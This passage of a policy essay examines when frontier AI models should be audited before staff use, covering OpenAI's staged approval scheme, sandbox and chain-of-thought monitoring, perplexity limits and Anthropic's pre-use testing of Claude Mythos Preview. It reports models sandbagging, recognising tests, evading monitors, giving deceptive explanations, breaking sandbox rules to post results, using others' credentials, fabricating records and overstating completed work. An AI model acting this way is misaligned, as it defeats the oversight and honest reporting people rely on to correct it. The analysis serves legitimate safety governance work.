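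A company could also keep repeated audits manageable by limiting which models need them, for example by requiring a full audit only above a capability threshold. The tripwires proposed by Stix and colleagues follow this logic, and weaker models would reach staff without delay. But the company has to measure a model's capabilities before it knows whether the model needs a full audit, and a scheming model might deliberately score low. An honest model can also cross the threshold later, through further training or access to better tools. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, it may never notice a large cumulative change. Comparing each version with the last fully audited one would help, as would setting the threshold well below the level that worries the company.

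Requiring an audit only before a model is used for AI research would target the work through which it can influence its successors. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Cundy and Duan (2025) propose safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, including tools to detect agents that start unauthorised training runs or otherwise misuse computing power, and enough security to prevent the theft of critical software. Both operate continuously, so they remain useful when the model changes. An audit's findings may not hold for a newer version, but a company could use an audited version for AI research and newer snapshots for everything else.

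It is hard to decide what counts as research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines "privileged tasks" as those that materially shape a developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. Its examples include generating training data, evaluating models, maintaining core infrastructure, and doing alignment and safety research. But Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work, even though a scheming model would have good reason to interfere with that work. If the purpose of the gate is to protect successors and future audits, safety research should be among the last uses to become exempt. Kwon and Casper raise the more general problem that, when rules depend on what a system does, regulators can't easily check a company's description of its use.

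Requiring tests before a model is used beyond a small group is close to METR's request for tests before "widespread" use. Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview is one example. This arrangement works best for a model that is still changing, because the same group can try each new snapshot before everyone else gets it. The group's work also provides evidence from real use, although it can do much less in a day or two than a full audit would.

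The number of people with access is a poor measure of risk, however. If 20 researchers each run 500 agent sessions a day, that is 10,000 sessions, and their work may affect the next model more than the whole sales department's. Stix and colleagues note that AI systems could even be a model's only users. They also warn that limiting access to a few people can reduce accountability, because fewer colleagues know what the model can do or how those people are using it.

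As an alternative to counting users, Kwon and Casper suggest limiting the total computing power a company may use to run a model before the company meets its obligations. Such a limit would be harder to game than a definition of "widespread", and would still work if staff gradually moved from experimenting with a model to depending on it. But answering millions of harmless questions can take as much computing power as rewriting a training program, so the limit would have to come with restrictions on the kind of work the model does.

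## The case for approval in stages, starting with training

Letting a small group try each new snapshot before everyone else gets it is already a simple form of staged approval. Supporters of a fuller version want the developer to justify every increase in a model's access, beginning during training. OpenAI has published a detailed scheme of this kind. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* bases the case for strengthening safeguards throughout training on the growing risk of developing and testing more capable models inside the company.

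### Why one date isn't enough

The other two rules require a point at which auditors can call the audit finished, and supporters of stages doubt that there is one. The model keeps changing, and each tool that staff connect gives it new ways to do damage. Some of the evidence is also missing early on, because nobody can study a model's record in real work before it has done any.

Safety cases suit approval in stages because each one concerns a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie the argument to "a given context", so a developer needs a new argument when the context changes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it, and counts designing, training and fine-tuning as development.

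Suppose that a full audit takes 90 days. An internal-use gate keeps the model from staff for all 90. Under staged approval, the developer might need 5 days of checks before staff can use the model to draft documents, 30 days before it can edit experimental code, and 90 days before it can touch the next model's training data. Each permission *k* then has its own gate, and the developer can open it on time only if

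*g*ₖ − *s* ≥ *d*ₖ,

where *d*ₖ is the time that the checks for that permission take. The audit is as long as before, but the developer gets some use out of the model in the meantime. The weak point is that someone has to work out correctly which checks each permission needs, and the permissions have to stay separate in practice. A model that can only draft documents may still persuade a researcher to change some code.

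Repeated testing is not new. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' early policies typically scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after it, and set conditions for halting. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *openai preparedness framework*, records that OpenAI's first framework called for dangerous-capability tests at least once for every doubling of "effective training compute", meaning computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms. Those tests mainly measured what a model could do. Staged approval adds evidence about how the model tends to behave and whether the safeguards around it would hold.

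### OpenAI's three stages

Under the scheme OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, a model moves through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. The company combines several kinds of protection so that the failure of one doesn't lead straight to harm. It relies on different protections at each stage because it knows little about a model's alignment at first and the model's access grows.

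During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, and it says it can't yet count on alignment to prevent harm. It relies mainly on three barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's privileges, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

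OpenAI also monitors the model while it works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes activation classifiers that inspect every token (a word or fragment of a word) the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A dangerous job could therefore run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Because the classifiers work on the model's internal activity, interpretability has a role at this stage even without a finished audit.

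Much of this monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves it out. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and measures it during training and before deployment.

Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. They can connect it to the internet and company systems, so the sandbox gives much less protection. OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. According to IT之家, at this stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, and it watches especially for models that get around security restrictions, take data out or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. The review before this stage looks like the hardest of the three to do well, because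 the company is replacing barriers it can test directly with a judgement about how the model will behave.

In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get the model, including through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can run on a customer's own computer. OpenAI again relies on alignment and system-level controls, but it can't put a customer's computer behind its own network perimeter.

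At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. In its post, OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group only recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and the board committee oversees the decision.

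### Safety cases for training runs

The first approval in OpenAI's plans comes before any staff use. For this approval, OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI grouped its first guidelines, from September 2026, into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them in some detail.

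One reason to start approval with training is what the training teaches the model. To avoid rewarding reward hacking, developers should use AI agents and human reviewers to clean up the training tasks, and tune the graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. They should also track whether the model recognises tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. Automated graders should not have access to the model's chain of thought, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

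Developers should also test containment by repeatedly attacking their own sandboxes and research infrastructure, using checkpoints from the training run itself once a safety analysis allows it. The attacks should cover every service the model could reach, even mundane ones such as a cache of web pages.

Monitoring should have high recall, meaning that it catches nearly all misaligned actions even if it also raises false alarms. A priority alert should reach a person on call and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. This is stricter than the monitoring in August, which gave staff half an hour to think. Developers should also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite, so that investigators can trust them later.

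Most of these requirements would reduce the damage from a model with bad goals without anyone discovering the goals. The parts about rewards and test recognition deal more directly with the model itself, but The Indian Express doesn't list an interpretability audit among the requirements. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not pretraining, and OpenAI says they don't cover internal or external deployment.

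By November OpenAI had gone somewhat further. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that researchers must link every research workload involving agentic inference (running a model as an agent) to an approved safety case. Each job gets an ID from the company's Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. If Control Room goes down, every request fails. This design makes the requirement harder for a company under pressure to neglect than a rule on paper, but it doesn't improve the safety cases themselves.

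OpenAI has also staged training by the size of the run. Help Net Security reported that in August the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. This helps only to the extent that results from small runs are a good guide to results from large ones.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a stronger proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He argues that the most surprising abilities of AI models come from pretraining, and that developers should decide together when to stop, using one measure of pretraining.

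A language model gives every possible next token a probability. To score it, researchers take text that the model did not train on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction scores 0. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. This score is also called cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to it. Pachocki's figures are for predicting OpenAI's internal code. The last column below converts his scores to typical (geometric mean) probabilities, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

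| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Models with seemingly small differences in score have had very different abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, and models scoring below 0.8 have shown what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before it got groundbreaking results, which started when it upgraded to a model scoring about 0.76. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

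He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, with AI quickly finding many improvements that make the next models better at finding more. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough. He expects abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 that he can't name and that developers may not be testing for. He also expects the main methods of alignment auditing to degrade further as models get better at recognising tests and training. If he is right, even a long audit could miss the new danger, because auditors have to know roughly what to look for.

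He proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate such models and red-team the safety cases (try to break their arguments) by the time anyone first uses the models. Staff are normally the first users, so in practice this review would have to finish before internal use. He also proposes that developers commit to common limits, measured by perplexity and other quantities, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

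The second proposal, a limit on pretraining, would have developers wait to build a model until the tools needed to audit it exist. With a gate on a finished model, auditors have to fit their work into the assurance window before the gate.

Pachocki himself points out several weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different evaluation data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest score the data allows. As models approach it, smaller improvements in score will mean larger gains in ability, so it is hard to decide how far apart to set successive limits.

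The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, adds to the comparison problem. Suppose two developers score their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text. One tokenizer produces 250 tokens and its model averages 0.80 per token, totaling 200. The other produces 200 longer tokens and its model averages 0.95, totaling 190. The second model predicted the text better despite its worse per-token score. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. It scored 0.819. According to thezvi, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that developers may need to agree on common data and report bits per byte instead, which removes the effect of token length.

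The gap that worries me most as a practical matter is in what perplexity leaves out.

Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its score. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki's proposal would therefore depend heavily on its "other measurements", which he doesn't specify.

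Some critics doubt the numbers. thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. A change of tokenizer after GPT-4 may also have affected the scores. PYMNTS, a business news site, cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. It also notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

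The measure also has supporters outside OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a natural quantity to track and limit. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks it is much better than counting computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Anthropic had not published comparable figures when thezvi wrote. The company prefers tests of capabilities, and it was in the quiet period after its stock market listing, which restricts what a company can safely disclose.

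### Staff who want training to stop

Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic would go further than Pachocki. The 24 November 2026 Axios report on the companies' unreleased models also described a disagreement about training. According to Daily Sabah, some insiders believe the problems with the newest models are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

They worried mainly that reinforcement learning can teach advanced models to game their rewards and get past guardrails, and that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. The most advanced internal systems have reportedly given deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to IBTimes UK. If so, a safety review that relies on a model's explanations becomes less reliable as models get smarter,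 which is when the company needs it most.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Neither spokesperson accepted or rejected a halt to training. Business Today notes that Anthropic did delay pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, but that delay doesn't address the concern that nobody can yet control the resulting model.

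It is hard to tell how common the demand for a halt is, because the sources are anonymous and the reports don't give the number on each side. More than a few people are concerned about speed. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. But signing a petition about pace is a much weaker position than wanting training to stop.

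### Whether the stages provide assurance

Adding reviews improves safety only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If each of three reviews has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous trait, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If a model that fools the first review also fools the other two, the chance stays at 60%. Evaluation awareness makes the second case more likely, because a model that recognises a test during training will probably recognise a similar one before release.

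OpenAI's research gives some reason to think that the tests are still informative. *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that did better on an evaluation also tended to do better in production. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in production than in comparable test cases, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which repeatedly vary a task to provoke misbehaviour and have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. The company plans to make this kind of auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which suggests that it isn't one yet.

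The more basic difficulty is that each stage produces evidence the company would have wanted before approving it. OpenAI says that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that internal use may not predict behaviour elsewhere because it reflects the habits of OpenAI's own researchers. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a long-running model in July 2026 exposed failures that earlier evaluations had missed, and the company paused access.

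Staged approval deliberately lets use begin before all the evidence exists. This is reasonable when the company can undo the harm. If a model with narrow permissions deletes some files, staff can restore them and withdraw the permission. But if it has quietly altered its successor's training data, withdrawing the permission doesn't repair the successor. Work that could cause this kind of harm has to wait for the evidence, however many stages there are.

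GPT-6.2 Astra shows how a staged review can approve a model even as some of the evidence gets worse. OpenAI put it on sale the day before publishing its three-stage scheme. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi goes through the system card and notes that it was the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it showed more signs of evaluation awareness, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI responded with heightened monitoring and alignment checks. These may have been enough for this model, but they relied partly on monitoring, and the model was in some respects harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki's milestone would address this problem directly by stopping developers from going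 past a limit until they had a better monitor.

A stage can hold a model back only if the company can fail it. Some of OpenAI's smaller controls meet this standard: Control Room denies requests when it breaks, and staff have to pause a job if they can't show that a serious alert is false. The November scheme has no such default for decisions to widen a model's access, and reviewers judge whether the protections are "sufficient". It would help if, before training, the company set the level of evaluation awareness or loss of monitorability that would stop a model from advancing, and then published it.

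The reviewers also have to be free to say no. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after the company fired them from its safety and alignment staff. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. They say the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. This is one side of a dispute, but a safety case depends on people inside the company being willing to challenge it. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how OpenAI has brought in outside assessors to examine models during training and internal use, to complement its safety cases.

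## How long models are used internally before release, and for what

Whether an audit at release comes too late depends partly on how long staff have already been using the model. Developers announce releases but seldom publish the date internal use began, so outsiders usually can't calculate the length of that period.

### The dated cases

Claude Mythos Preview seems to be the only recent frontier model whose exact dates of internal and external release are both public. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the limited release on 7 April, 42 days later. The IAPS guide to risk reporting, which uses Mythos Preview as its example, puts the usual period of internal use before release at "weeks or months".

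The general public waited longer for Mythos, which Anthropic held back until June by Amodei's account, 97 to 126 days after staff started using it. Anthropic kept changing the model after February, so customers probably didn't get the version that staff had started with. A rule requiring an audit "at release" would have to specify which release it means, because the audit could have been due six weeks or more than three months after internal use began.

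OpenAI's long-running model was reportedly running internally by 11 May 2026 and was still unreleased on 20 July, at least 70 days later. Transformer reports that the model posted its results on GitHub at least ten weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident on 20 July. OpenAI also wrote that day that it had announced the model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture "about two months ago", which means the model was at work by about 20 May. The GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation, so it doesn't prove that staff were already relying on the model. The 70 days also include a pause of unknown length.

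METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively. When METR published on 5 November, Model 2 had finished training at least 97 days earlier. Four days later, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos, but the codenames make it impossible to tell whether these included any of the three models.

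| Model | Earliest known work inside the company | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (limited release) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos (public release) | 24 February 2026 | June 2026 | 97–126 days |
| OpenAI's long-running model | by 11 May 2026 | none by 20 July 2026 | at least 70 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | unknown; training ended in July 2026 | none by 5 November 2026 | at least 97 days after training |

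This sample is very small and probably skewed. The dates are public because Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, OpenAI's model broke out of its sandbox, and METR was investigating how fast Anthropic was moving. Ordinary upgrades may well spend less time in internal use before release. Many developers also haven't disclosed how long outside evaluators get with their models, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with help from Claude.

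Companies may never release some of their internal systems. An August 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers cited "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and keeps for its staff. The commentary argued that companies have a growing reason to keep such systems internal, since selling a model that speeds up research also speeds up competitors' research.

### What staff use the models for

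Coding is the easiest internal use to measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. That month it also said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer. Both figures come from Anthropic's own records and measure the quantity of code, so verbose model-written code raises them. The baseline for the eightfold comparison also includes years when Anthropic's staff wrote all their code themselves. Neither figure separates work done with unreleased models from work done with released ones.

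Transformer reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the share of the company's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold over six months. A share can grow that much only if it starts at 1% or less, so it could still be modest at the end of the period. The figure measures how much computing power OpenAI used for this work, not what the work produced.

Mythos Preview's system card gives examples of how employees used the model. One employee asked it for a tutorial on adapting optimisations for graphics chips to another kind of chip, found four factual errors, and kept finding errors even after asking for fact-checks. Another was simplifying the in-house software that runs agents and asked whether a certain piece of code was necessary. The model gave two confident, contradictory explanations, and got the right answer only when the employee told it to run a test.

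The third job was to make a program faster. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with names like "grind", rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. The 1.4% difference came from noise. Anthropic picked these examples to illustrate the model's limits, so they aren't typical. But they show that staff gave an unreleased model jobs close to the company's research, including work on the tools that other agents run on.

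Internal models also produce research results. OpenAI's long-running model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It devised a new schedule for shrinking the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. This was the result it posted on GitHub against instructions. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and a series of record-setting entries built on it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, generated one of those entries while testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. An unreleased OpenAI model had therefore contributed to work by a competitor's model, which no check at release could have prevented.

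Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. According to Exame, the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. The proof is good evidence of what the model can do in mathematics, but mathematics is unusually suited to AI because a program can check the answer, which is often not possible in AI research.

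Staff estimates of how useful these models are rose quickly during 2026. In the spring, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it. By the autumn, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, The Indian Express reports. Staff had given half that figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR collected these figures through informal Slack polls and interviews. The figures are guesses, because nobody can observe how long the same work would have taken without AI, and people who enjoy a tool may guess high.

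### Whether internal use has doubled the pace of progress

A twelvefold gain in productivity would not make AI improve 12 times as fast because, as Anthropic explained in April, extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Doubling the headcount or each person's output would raise the rate of progress much less than twofold. If the rate of progress grew with the square root of research effort, for example, researchers would have to become four times as productive to double it.

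The distinction matters because of how Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, treats AI that does AI research. In April the relevant threshold required either that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI had dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic counted only the acceleration caused by AI, since a company can also move faster by hiring people or buying computers.

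Anthropic measures the overall pace of capability gains with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores on hundreds of benchmarks into one measure by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. Anthropic then divides the index's recent growth rate by an earlier one. Mythos Preview was above the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research and concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also lost one way of checking, because Mythos Preview beat the human-level thresholds on nearly all the automated research tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out such abilities.

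Anthropic's position became harder to maintain over the summer. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

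METR's own estimate replaces the earlier finding of no doubling. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on METR's index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this share was uncertain. If the share is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

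Whether this crosses the threshold depends on the wording. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold in the July version of the policy, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. On that reading, the whole 1.9 counts, and so does any further acceleration the company expects. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

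Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised an analysis by Anthropic, including where it stands against the threshold.

The 1.9 figure is the best available because METR reached it independently. However, it still relies on Anthropic's data and index, and benchmarks mostly test well-defined tasks. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. There has been no comparable public assessment of OpenAI.

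### What the dates mean for an audit

Suppose that an audit of Mythos Preview needed 30 days and began on 23 February, the day before staff got the model. The table shows how many days each gate would have left for the audit, and how a 90-day audit starting the same day would have fared. It uses 1 June as the public release date, the earliest day consistent with Amodei's account.

| Gate | Days available | 30-day audit | 90-day audit |
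|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 24 February | 1 | 29 days short | 89 days short |
| Limited release, 7 April | 43 | fits, with 13 days to spare | 47 days short |
| Public release, 1 June | 98 | fits, with 68 days to spare | fits, with 8 days to spare |

Anthropic could have satisfied an internal-use gate by keeping the model from staff for another 29 days, until 25 March. If partners had still received it on 7 April, staff would have had 13 days with it instead of 42, leaving much less time to notice problems in real work. Keeping the full 42 days would have delayed the limited release to 6 May. Alternatively, the audit could have begun on 25 January, on a snapshot about a month older than the version staff received.

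Of these gates, only the public release leaves room for a 90-day audit, and only because Anthropic was worried enough to hold the model back. For a model with a six-week gap and no limited release, the audit would delay the launch whichever gate was used.

A newer model can also finish training before an audit of the current one is complete. If auditors had spent 90 days on Model 2, starting when its training ended in July, they would have finished between 29 September and 29 October. By then Model 3 had finished training or was about to, and Model 4 would soon follow. Staff who wanted the most capable system would probably have switched to a newer model, though the audit could still have been useful because models from the same company share training methods and tools.

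Internal use makes this worse if it speeds up research. The following numbers are illustrative. Assume that the next model is due in 180 days at the current pace, and that giving staff the new model makes all the remaining work 1.5 times as fast. The successor then arrives in 180 ÷ 1.5 = 120 days. Auditors lose 60 days in which they could have designed tests, improved interpretability tools and hired people. In general, if the successor is due in *T* days and internal use multiplies the pace by *r*, they lose

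*T* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

Auditors lose less time if some development steps can't go faster. If 60 of the 180 days are a training run on a fixed number of chips, only the other 120 shrink, to 80, and the successor arrives after 140 days. Auditors can also use the new model to work faster. If the whole 180 days shrank to 120 but the model made audit preparation 1.2 times as fast, auditors would have the equivalent of 144 days at the old pace, a loss of 36. They would lose nothing if internal use sped up safety work as much as capabilities research, but that seems unlikely while so much of an audit is people reading transcripts and arguing about what they mean.

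If every new model multiplied the pace by another 1.5, the intervals would shrink from 180 days to 120, 80 and 53. A 90-day audit would fit into the first two intervals but not the third. Real development may not follow this pattern, but METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

Waiting also delays the successor by less than the length of the wait. With the same illustrative numbers, if staff work at the old pace for the first 29 days and do the remaining 151 days' worth of work 1.5 times as fast, the successor arrives after about 130 days instead of 120, a delay of about 10 days. This leaves out any advantage that a competitor gains in the meantime, and the delays add up if every model has to wait.

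### Short gaps and small leads

This argument would be much weaker if models spent only a few days inside the company. If staff got a model on Monday and the public got it on Thursday, an internal-use gate would come only three days before a release gate, and the model could do little internal work in between. Auditors would still not have more time, because a 30-day audit started on the Sunday before would finish almost as late for the release as for internal use.

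The argument would also be weaker if unreleased models were little better than public ones. Staff already use the best released model, so *r* in the formula is the improvement over that model. At *r* = 1.05, a successor due in 180 days arrives after about 171, and auditors lose only nine days. Most of the 2026 figures compare AI with no AI, so they are poor estimates of this smaller difference. Anthropic's productivity survey is an exception, since employees reported a gain with the newest internal model that was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5.

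The other evidence points the same way, but it has gaps. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI systems that build their own successors), thezvi accepts that the public models alone could instead show steady progress with one jump at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the scores of internal models are included. The estimate was at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, before METR's 1.9. So the internal models are far enough ahead on benchmarks to change the trend.

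The evidence for OpenAI is more indirect because it comes mainly from anonymous sources in Mills's Axios report, many of whom are worried about the models. Exame treats GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which went on sale a week before that report, as separate from the unreleased systems that employees were debating. Outsiders can't tell how far ahead the unreleased systems are or how long they have been in use without scores on common benchmarks and the date OpenAI's staff first used them.

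## What checks before internal use have caught and missed

An internal-use gate is worth having only if its checks can find dangerous traits. The fullest public account of such checks is Anthropic's description of the day it spent testing Claude Mythos Preview before giving staff access. The same document lists what went wrong afterwards.

### The 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview

With earlier models, Anthropic relied on tests it ran during training. Once the results looked good, staff could connect a snapshot of the model to coding agents, including agents in "auto mode", where software blocks actions that look dangerous and lets the agent carry out the rest without asking. Mythos Preview's abilities grew so much during training that Anthropic no longer trusted this routine. A misaligned model with that access could act against the company from inside its own systems.

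The 24 hours of restricted testing were a response to that risk. The dozen or so checks that staff ran in parallel included:

- a scaled-up run of the automated behavioural audit, and a variant in which researchers used steering to suppress the model's recognition of tests;
- tests of whether the model could evade safeguards;
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring low on tests of dangerous capabilities;
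- measurements of how much reasoning the model could do in a single forward pass, one run through the network, without writing anything down;
- a replay of a week of real prompts that staff had given to internal coding agents, with monitors examining what the new model did;
- a review of its recent behaviour in reinforcement learning;
- attempts by security specialists to get it to leak its weights or steal the company's root cryptographic keys, which protect many other secrets.

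The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The snapshot refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure. Once, when given a malicious system prompt, it told the user about the prompt instead of acting on it.

The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Its single-pass reasoning was also much stronger, which makes it more plausible that a model could scheme without leaving a written trace. It claimed to have completed steps it had not, and it submitted proofs it knew were wrong on hard mathematics problems. Its competence made these lies harder to spot in transcripts, though testers could still find them.

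The test therefore picked up several bad tendencies in a mild form but did not reveal how serious they could become. Anthropic acknowledges that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use. In a later retrospective, the company called the test a coarse go/no-go check and gave several reasons for its limits. The behaviour it feared most occurs in long agentic sessions, and the investigator model has difficulty faking very long ones convincingly. Many of the worst actions are also rare, so testers need a great many transcripts to see one. Only a few people had access to the model, which reduced the variety of tasks it received. Testers had only a day, so they concentrated on blatant failures. Anthropic also wished it had rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot to fix technical problems before the 24 hours began.

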